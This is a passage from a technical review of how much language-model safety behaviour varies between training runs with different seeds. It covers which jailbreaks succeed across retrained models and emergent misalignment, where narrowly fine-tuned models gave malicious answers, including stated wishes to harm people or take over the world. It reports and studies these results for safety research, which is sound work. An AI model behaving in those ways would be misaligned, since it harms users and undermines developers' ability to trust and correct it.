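| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The test has 50,000 images, so if the networks made their errors independently on each image, chance could account for a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on the pixelated copies. The networks really did differ in their accuracy on these copies, and their scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which would do best. Pretraining on far more data did not remove the problem. Among 30 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned from one much larger pretrained model, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

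### Language models pretrained many times

Researchers at Google pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) explained that most published findings about BERT came from one *artifact*, the released model (the instance, in this report's terms), while readers took them as findings about the *procedure* that produced it (the recipe). On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and scored below all of them on a reading-comprehension test. The original data were no longer available, so small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. The researchers also developed the multi-bootstrap, a statistical method for analysing such collections of models.

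BERT fills in missing words and does not write text as a chatbot does. For models that predict the next token, the main collection of repeated training runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was much the same across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had spikes in the loss during training.

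Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.7 early in training, when the models were only beginning to give non-random answers, and later settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly across the options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option about 62% of the time.

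*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar pattern in next-token probabilities. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. The larger models converged again faster, while the smaller ones never did. This is a reason to expect less variation in today's much larger models, at least on common text, since convergence was least reliable for rare words.

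Evidence from models with more than a billion weights is limited and mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points, enough to reverse the apparent effect of the training method under study. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied widely across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed, although one common benchmark and the models' general prediction error were fairly stable.

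Fine-tuned models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual items. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model ten times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Accuracy averaged 84% with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, yet any two of the ten models gave different answers to nearly 10% of the items.

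### Differences that the usual score misses

A model's pretraining seed can affect what it later learns from fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw code names for the cities but no coordinates, so they had to infer the cities' locations from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating angles between lines that join cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the final test did.

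The pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Picking the models with the lowest loss would have helped little, because only 2 of the 27 best by that measure were among the 15 that did well on the mixed test. Success on the fine-tuning task was not very informative either, since half the models scored 89% or more on examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seeds mattered much less than pretraining seeds, except for models near the middle of the range.

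Yang and Park also traced the cause to the models' internal maps, which were better in some models than in others. When they trained a poor model to copy a good model's internal activity, its accuracy on the mixed test rose from the floor to about 28%. Training it to copy the good model's outputs had no effect. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, but the experiment closely resembles safety training, where a developer teaches a behaviour on some examples and relies on the model to extend it to others.

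*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a larger difference between runs. The study trained open models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and repeated one configuration three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than the effect of any change the study had made to the data or the method. The prompts asked for a final line in a set format, which the three models left out of 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers, respectively. The models always output the most probable token during testing, so ordinary sampling noise cannot explain these differences.

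All three models reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to. It makes sense that this behaviour, which appeared in nearly every training example, was stable across runs while a formatting habit was not. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may go wrong in this way, but with only three runs, the true share could be almost anything.

The most extreme figures concern *certified robustness*, the share of test images for which software can prove that no small change to the pixels would alter a classifier's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at one size of pixel change averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that look for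 frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao also collected 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points.

These numbers depend partly on how Le and Cao set up their experiment. They stopped training when a network reached a target accuracy, which by itself makes the accuracies similar. Many methods for improving robustness reward it during training, which theirs did not, so the spread under those methods could be smaller. They also measured the 28.9-point spread where robustness falls steeply. When the permitted pixel change grew from 0.006 to 0.008, average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. Networks that differed by only about 0.001 in the change they could withstand would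 therefore show roughly the same spread. Still, a 5-point gain measured on one network per method does not show that the method caused the gain.

### When differences between runs are harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that much of the variation between runs is an artifact of small test sets. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, which suggests that trying many seeds and keeping the best does little to improve accuracy on new images.

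The explanation is that the networks made nearly independent errors. Suppose that a share εᵢ of all runs gets image i wrong, and that a mistake on one image makes mistakes on others neither more nor less likely. A run's test score then behaves like the average of n biased coin flips, and its variance is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Only the excess variance reflects real differences in quality, meaning accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar images. The standard deviation of those real differences is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. The estimate for ImageNet was about the same. The choice of run therefore makes almost no difference to average accuracy on such images.

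Jordan's own experiments show that the argument depends on three conditions. First, training has to run long enough. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points. Second, training has to be stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, and the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger, which is known for erratic fine-tuning. Third, the test data have to resemble the training data. For ImageNet classifiers, the real standard deviation rose from 0.034 points on ordinary photographs to 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. That is still small, and far below the 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found for pixelated images, so the size of the effect depends on how the test data differ.

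Le and Cao doubted that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness, and they had good evidence for the digit networks. They split their 100 test images in half, as Jordan had done, and the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation above 0.96. Seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, so luck alone did not explain the differences between networks. For the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so chance could explain more of the differences.

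Even where Jordan's conditions hold, the conclusion applies only to averages. Two classifiers with the same true accuracy can fail on different images, which matters to anyone who depends on a particular answer. It would also matter if two language models had equal refusal rates but one reliably answered a dangerous request that the other refused.

Jordan's argument is most plausible for the average refusal rate when the test uses plainly worded harmful requests, since these resemble the examples in safety training. It is weaker for jailbreaks, which people design to differ from what a model has learned to refuse. Post-training is also short, and the results for BERT and the Greek models suggest that it may not be stable.

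## Do models retrained from one recipe refuse the same harmful requests?

In their experiments with 150 small models, Chang and colleagues found that two models pretrained separately from one recipe fail on many of the same jailbreaks but differ noticeably on the rest. Two models that share pretrained weights and differ only in their post-training seed fail on almost exactly the same prompts. A model's average failure rate also varied between runs, usually by a few percentage points.

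### 25 recipes and 150 instances

The pretrained models came from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models for comparing pretraining data. Its 25 datasets differ in where the text came from and how the makers filtered and mixed it. The architecture and training procedure are the same throughout, so each dataset defines one recipe. Each recipe has six instances from three pretraining runs.

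All 150 models went through the same published post-training procedure, Tülu 3. Its fine-tuning stage for them has 866,138 examples, of which 110,800 concern safety. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that normally comes last, because it adds no safety data.

They took their prompts from seven public sources and removed those that overlapped with the post-training data. Of the 6,226 that remained, 1,240 were plainly worded harmful requests and 1,774 were harmless. The main analysis used the other 3,212, each of which wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. Of these, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 *templates*, which are reusable texts that people have written to get round refusals.

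Each instance answered every prompt 20 times, giving about 9.6 million answers to the jailbreaks alone. An instance's *failure rate* on a prompt is the share of its non-garbled answers that the judge did not label as refusals.

### Removing sampling noise from the comparison

Chang and colleagues compared two instances by calculating the correlation between the instances' failure rates across the 3,212 prompts. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation measures agreement about *which* prompts succeed, so it could still be 1 if one instance failed ten percentage points more often than the other on every prompt.

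Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues therefore used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of failure rates. To find an instance's reliability, the researchers split its 20 answers per prompt into two sets of 10 and calculated the correlation h between the two sets' failure rates. Failure rates based on 20 answers are less noisy than those based on 10, so they converted h into the reliability of the full set with the formula ρ = 2h/(1 + h). For the recipe they studied most closely, reliabilities were around 0.945. Pairs of instances of that recipe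 with the same pretrained weights had an average observed correlation of 0.930, so the corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945, or about 0.984.

A separate experiment suggests that the correction works. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same pretrained weights with the same post-training seed, changing only how the work was divided among the processors. The average correlation between the first and second versions was 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

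### Which jailbreaks succeed

The table compares three kinds of pair. A prompt "nearly always works" if the instance fails on at least nine answers in ten. The last column shows how often two templates swapped order on the second instance when one had done 10 to 20 points better than the other on the first.

| The two instances | Corrected correlation | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other | Order of two templates reversed |
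|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained weights, different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Same recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A squared correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other can account for. This share of the variation between prompts is about 97% for instances with the same pretrained weights and about 66% for instances from different pretraining runs.

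The three kinds of pair ranked in this order in all 25 recipes. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only a further 0.032. This surprised Chang and colleagues, who had predicted in their preregistration that the dataset would matter at least as much as the pretraining run.

The small effect of the data may be partly due to similarities among the 25 datasets. They come from five families, and ten are versions or mixtures of a single web collection. One of those ten keeps only the top 3% of documents according to a filter for educational text, and its models had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models trained on other data. A more varied set of datasets might have had a larger effect.

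The title *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* overstates the disagreement. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one instance and tried them on another, pretrained separately with the same recipe. The prompts succeeded 93% as often on the second instance. Only about 0.2% of prompts, or roughly seven per pair of instances, worked at least nine times in ten on one instance and at most one time in ten on the other. An effective jailbreak will therefore usually work on a retrained model too, though perhaps less reliably.

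Attack rankings are less consistent between instances. The template with the highest success rate on one instance also ranked first on another in 67% of pairs with the same pretrained weights, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Some of these changes must reflect near-ties, since each template was scored on only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by more than 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed their order 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a new post-training seed.

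Much of the agreement between separate runs arises because some templates are strong and some requests are easy to refuse, whatever the model. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects for each instance and subtracted them, leaving only how well a particular template works with a particular request. After this subtraction, the correlation was still 0.946 between instances with the same pretrained weights, but fell to 0.421 between instances from different runs.

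These details are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one instance from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among the instances with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same run all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

Separate runs agreed more closely on plainly worded harmful requests, with a corrected correlation of 0.890. This fits the expectation that models vary less on prompts that resemble their safety training. Separate runs still agreed less on these requests than instances with the same pretrained weights, which had a correlation of 0.990.

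Chang and colleagues also traced part of the disagreement to a single number, the strength of the model's *refusal direction* on each prompt. Earlier research had found this direction, a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests. For each jailbreak prompt, they measured the pattern's strength in one instance and adjusted a second instance, from another run, to match. This raised the agreement between the two instances' failure rates about halfway to the level normally seen between instances with the same pretrained weights. Agreement fell when they matched the second instance to values from the wrong prompts. The experiment covered one recipe and one point in the network, and the other half of the disagreement remains unexplained.

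### How often jailbreaks succeed

The pretraining data had little influence on which jailbreaks worked, but apparently more on how many did. Chang and colleagues took each instance's average failure rate on the jailbreaks and divided the variance across the 150 instances into three parts:

| Source | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
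| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The two kinds of retraining together account for about as much as the dataset. The order of the sources is uncertain because the intervals are wide and the shares depend on the judge model. With a second judge model, the dataset's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%.

In percentage points, the standard deviation was 3.5 between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Sampling noise added only 0.15. An instance differs from its recipe's average because of both its pretraining run and its post-training seed, so the standard deviation of that difference is about √(2.7² + 2.1²), or 3.4 points. This is the 3.44-point standard error mentioned earlier, which Chang and colleagues calculated from unrounded figures. That error is about as large as the typical difference between recipes.

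A researcher who wants to know which of two datasets produces the safer model can therefore easily get the wrong answer. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of recipes using one instance of each, in all 36 possible combinations, and checked each result against the recipes' six-instance averages. The single instances gave the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons, where a coin toss would give 50%. Most of the errors involved recipes that were close together. The error rate was 45% for recipes less than one point apart and 0.6% for those at least eight points apart. The true overall rate may be slightly higher than 23.4%, because the six-instance averages include the two instances being compared.

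Average failure rates on plain requests also depended on the pretraining run, at least in the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely. They post-trained each of its three pretrained models with four seeds. The four instances from the first run failed on 22.1% to 24.8% of answers to plain harmful requests, while the eight from the other two runs failed on 26.7% to 29.5%. Jordan attributes differences between image classifiers to runs erring independently on a small test set, but that effect is too small to explain this gap. If runs disagreed independently on each of the 1,240 requests, as much as a correlation of 0.89 implies, their averages would typically differ by only about half a percentage point, whereas the first and second runs differ by almost five.

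On jailbreaks, the same three runs averaged 48.4%, 48.8% and 49.4%. The run that refused plain requests most often was hardly better than the other two at resisting jailbreaks, so a tester could not have predicted one score from the other.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues could explain the close agreement between instances with the same pretrained weights by either the weights themselves or the pretraining seed behind them. The two reruns of one pretraining run with its original seed, described earlier, separate these explanations.

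After post-training, instances from the original run and its two same-seed reruns had an average corrected correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same recipe, the figure was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for instances with the same pretrained weights. Repeating the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those two figures. The benefit was also inconsistent, since runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds on which harmless prompts to refuse.

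In short test runs, three models trained with the same seed and identical starting weights already differed after the first training step, by a few millionths of the size of the weights. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. In the full reruns, which lasted 69,369 steps, the distance between the final weights and the original model's was about 94% of what a different seed would produce.

Chang and colleagues also pretrained two models that each combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 when models shared only the starting weights or only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither.

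Two instances therefore need to share pretrained weights to have the same particular weaknesses. Publishing only the seed, data and code does not let outsiders recreate those weaknesses. Post-training is much more repeatable than pretraining. In the check on the noise correction, repeating post-training from the same weights with the same seed reproduced the failure rates almost perfectly.

### Changes after pretraining

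Post-training data had a much larger effect than the post-training seed, which changed only the order of the examples. When Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public collections, instances with the same pretrained weights but different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. The average failure rate fell from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels. Most of the disagreement was on prompts from one source, WildJailbreak, whose training examples had been part of the original safety data. The finding that the pretraining run matters more than the data therefore applies only to pretraining data, and only when post-training is the same.

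Users often fine-tune models, and this can weaken refusals even if the new examples are harmless. Fraser and colleagues studied how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset, none related to safety, and trained every combination of model and dataset with five seeds.

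Harmfulness increased substantially in all four combinations, so the main finding does not depend on a lucky seed, although the size of the increase varies with the seed. The range from 0.73 to 0.82 reported earlier came from the Llama model after four passes through Dolly. Sampling noise contributed to that range but probably does not explain all of it, because with 440 prompts, noise alone would give five scores a range of at most about 0.05 on average. However, Fraser and colleagues chose this range as the most extreme of many, and the typical spread was smaller.

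Smaller effects were harder to establish. The fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one model could have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues reported overall scores but did not examine whether models fine-tuned with different seeds fulfilled different harmful requests.

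Two models can also refuse equally often and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights. They continued pretraining each copy on a different kind of text, using 500 million tokens, about 1% of the number already used to train the model. One copy received ordinary web text, for example, and another received text about safety, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

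At that point the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Lu and colleagues then trained them with direct preference optimization on examples that rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also lowered the rates, by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

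The timing of the safety text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of requests, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points, while the copy trained on it first lost 50.7.

These copies differed in their data, so the study does not measure between-run variance. Its three seeds varied only the later training and the tests, so it does not show how much would change if a copy repeated its last 500 million tokens. Still, a safety test before the final stage of training would have rated the copies as equal. Separate runs of one recipe might have similar hidden differences, as Yang and Park found with their models of city locations, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

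The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so it seems to have kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognise harm.

### Would larger models differ as much?

Model size is the most serious limitation of all this evidence. Leading commercial models are far larger than any Chang and colleagues tested. They also go through much more post-training and refuse most jailbreaks.

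Chang and colleagues predicted that the gap between models that share pretrained weights and models that share only a recipe would shrink as models grew. To look for this trend, they repeated part of the study with smaller models.

| Weights | Same pretrained weights | Same recipe, different run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
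| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The gap is smallest for the largest models, but it is larger for the middle size than for the smallest. The smallest models also failed on 78% of the jailbreaks, which left less room for prompts to differ. When the judge labelled answers as harmful or harmless instead of as refusals or non-refusals, the gap grew with model size, from 0.064 to 0.165. These figures cannot be extrapolated to a model hundreds of times larger.

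The convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found in larger models is one reason to expect less variation. The study by Lu and colleagues provides another, since the advantage from the final 500 million tokens shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the model had already seen 4 trillion tokens. However, that result concerns the length of pretraining, and training on a short stretch of unusual data near the end is different from a whole new run.

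Two instances that each fail on only 5% of prompts could fail on entirely different ones. This could matter more than the average failure rate to a developer who blocks the jailbreaks found on one instance and then retrains.

In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, pretraining a model with 1 billion weights took about 745 hours of processor time, and post-training took about 30. Repeating only the post-training therefore takes about 1/25 as much processor time, but it would have missed most of the variation in which jailbreaks succeed on these models.

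## Do models retrained from one recipe become misaligned to the same degree?

A model that refuses every harmful request can still give harmful advice in response to an innocent question. The few studies that repeat training and test for this behaviour mostly find similar degrees of misalignment across seeds. But they usually repeat only a short fine-tuning stage, two or three times, and the best-known result on reinforcement learning comes from a single training run.

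Most of the evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, some of which expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with eight open questions, and its judge labelled 7.5% of the model's answers as misaligned, against 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. Such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues,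 2025) traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens this pattern, and suppressing it reduces the misalignment.

### Twelve models with two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, scoring more than a million answers. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and did this with two seeds. They gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each sentence. A judge scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Their measure was the gap between the two copies' average scores, which excludes any damage that fine-tuning on secure code also does.

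They call a model's misalignment *consistent* if the gap is statistically significant with both seeds. Only 2 of the 12 models met this standard. In the table, a positive gap means that the copy trained on insecure code was worse, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Model | Weights | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* | Consistent |
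| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* | Consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* | None |

Five of the other six models had no significant gap with either seed, and the sixth has a result for only one seed.

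A researcher with only the first seed would have found misalignment in 2 of 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and might have concluded that smaller models do not become misaligned. With only the second seed, the researcher would have found it in 5 of 11, including a model with 30 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion weights, but this depends on their requirement that results be significant for both seeds.

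The seeds differed less than the word "inconsistent" suggests. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first seed's gap was 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051, which puts it 1.95 standard errors from zero, so its standard error was about 0.99/1.95 = 0.51. If the second seed's standard error was similar, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of √(0.51² + 0.51²), or 0.72. That difference is 1.07, or about 1.5 standard errors. The same calculation gives 0.7 standard errors for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base, so all three differences are below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

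Requiring significance in both seeds also undercounts moderate effects. Suppose a model's true gap is the same in every run and large enough for each test to detect it half the time. Both tests will then be significant in only a quarter of such experiments, and exactly one will be significant in half. The count of 2 in 12 is therefore a poor guide to how often retraining changes the outcome.

The clearest disagreement in the table is for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein list as unaffected. Its two gaps are both small, but they have opposite signs and are about 2.8 standard errors apart. The significance tests may miss other real differences between runs because they count variation between prompts as noise. Both seeds were tested on the same prompts, so the true noise when comparing seeds is probably smaller.

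### When the damage appears

The timing of misalignment differed more between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last copy without a significant gap. For Qwen3-235B, that copy came from step 24 with the first seed, when the model had learned 97% of the insecure-coding skill, and from step 12 with the second, when it had learned 75%. The paper's main remedy is to stop training early, but a developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have stopped the second run too late.

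On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, four models became significantly less truthful with both seeds and five with only one. Qwen3-235B was among the five, even though its misalignment was consistent.

For two models, the seed seemed to change how the untruthfulness developed. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed no significant loss of truthfulness up to step 20, by which time it had fully learned to write insecure code. With the second seed, the loss was significant after step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the skill. Early stopping would have worked only in the first run. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast with the seeds reversed. Schreiber and Goldstein regard the two patterns as ends of a spectrum. They may be right, but two runs per model are too few to show whether intermediate patterns exist.

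### Shifts and splits

Retraining can change a misalignment rate in two ways. In a *shift*, all the models trained from the recipe behave similarly, and their rates differ by a few points. In a *split*, some of the models become misaligned and others do not.

Two hypothetical recipes each produce ten instances of a model. With recipe A, five instances give misaligned answers 4% of the time and five do so 6% of the time. With recipe B, nine instances do so 1% of the time and one does so 41% of the time. Both recipes average 5%. If a tester pools 1,000 answers from each instance, each recipe yields 500 misaligned answers out of 10,000, and the usual formula gives 5% ± 0.4% for both.

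A developer releases only one instance, though, and no instance of recipe B has a rate close to 5%. The developer would have a 90% chance of getting a model that is better than the average suggests and a 10% chance of getting one that is far worse. The biology paper *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) similarly argues that reporting only the average or best result for simulated animals that learn by trial and error hides the range of behaviours that emerge.

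The standard deviation is 1.1 points for recipe A and 12.6 for recipe B, which shows that instances of recipe B vary more. But it cannot distinguish a split into two groups from a wide, even spread, so readers need to see the rate for every instance. Even those rates may not be enough when there are few instances, since two runs of recipe B would both look good 81% of the time.

The alignment scores in the table look more like shifts, because no model had a large gap with one seed and no gap with the other. The Greek-language models described earlier look more like a split, since only one of the three often left out the required final line, but that was a formatting habit.

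Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a second kind of outcome. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which might push a model towards a different solution. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the advice at least as well as the other but stayed better aligned.

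The largest such difference was small, and it kept shrinking as more answers were collected, as expected if it were mostly sampling noise. This is evidence that no well-aligned solution is easily reached in that setting. However, it covers only one model and one dataset, and the runs used different schedules, so they did not all follow the same recipe. A bad outcome that occurs in one run out of twenty could also easily have been absent from these runs.

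### Stronger and weaker effects

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 26 datasets, training three models with different seeds on each. Two of the datasets were secure and insecure code. The other 24 were advice written by GPT-4o in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version for each field. They tested the models on 44 prompts. All the wrong datasets caused misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. The paper plots the three models for each dataset separately, but its discussion of them does not quantify how much they differ.

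The eight kinds of wrong advice all had effects of similar size, larger than the effect of insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the same contrast, with insecure code producing a significant gap in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed and reckless medical advice producing one in all 12 models they tried. This is partly expected, since some of their test sentences concern human safety, as did the medical examples. Still, any single run is likely to show an effect this large.

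Small effects are different. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, studied *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the original model stays fixed. Cundy suspected that a small adapter cannot hold a new skill and changes the model's whole character instead. To test this, Cundy trained adapters of 18 sizes on insecure code, with three seeds for each size. On average, misalignment was highest at an intermediate size.

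However, the misalignment rate was only around 2%, and Cundy calls the results "quite noisy". The post reports averages without the spread between seeds. If each model gave 800 answers, roughly the number Schreiber and Goldstein collected on the same kind of questions, a rate of 2% would have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The highest and lowest rates among three identical models would then typically differ by about 0.8 points. Most of the effect came from two questions, so it is unclear whether the peak reflects a general effect of adapter size.

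Some errors come from the training recipe, and running more seeds may not reveal them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice restored good behaviour within about 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This apparent resistance came from a flaw in the recipe, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model. Repeating the first version with ten seeds could have produced the same misleading result ten times.

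### Alignment midtraining

*Alignment midtraining* means training a pretrained model, before post-training, on many documents about how an AI should behave. It is meant to help the model draw the right lessons from later examples that fit more than one motive. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented job in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew.

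After midtraining, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the motives conflicted. A model with 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and 37% of the time if it had read only unrelated text. But when they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate for the model that had read about the charter fell from 90% to 13%.

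Most of these percentages each come from one trained model, because further midtraining runs would have taken too much time and computing power. Baines and colleagues did repeat the last fine-tuning stage several times on a smaller model with 12 billion weights, but they plot the results without stating the spread in numbers. The jailbreak experiments showed that repeating only the last stage can miss most of the variation between instances.

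The paper's full results allow a rough estimate of the missing variation. Four control versions of a model with 27 billion weights were trained on amounts of unrelated text ranging from 5 million to 190 million tokens. There is no obvious reason why more unrelated text would favour either motive. Yet after the same ambiguous fine-tuning, the four versions followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of decisions. The standard deviation is almost 8 percentage points, while sampling noise should be about 1 point with 3,000 decisions per model. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 21%, 29%, 18% and 22%. These are not true repeats, since the amount of text differed, but they suggest that chance in training matters here.

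When every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, the same four versions of the larger model followed it 96% or 97% of the time. Rates that high leave little room for variation, but underspecification would also predict less variation here than with the ambiguous examples, which leave open whether to follow the charter.

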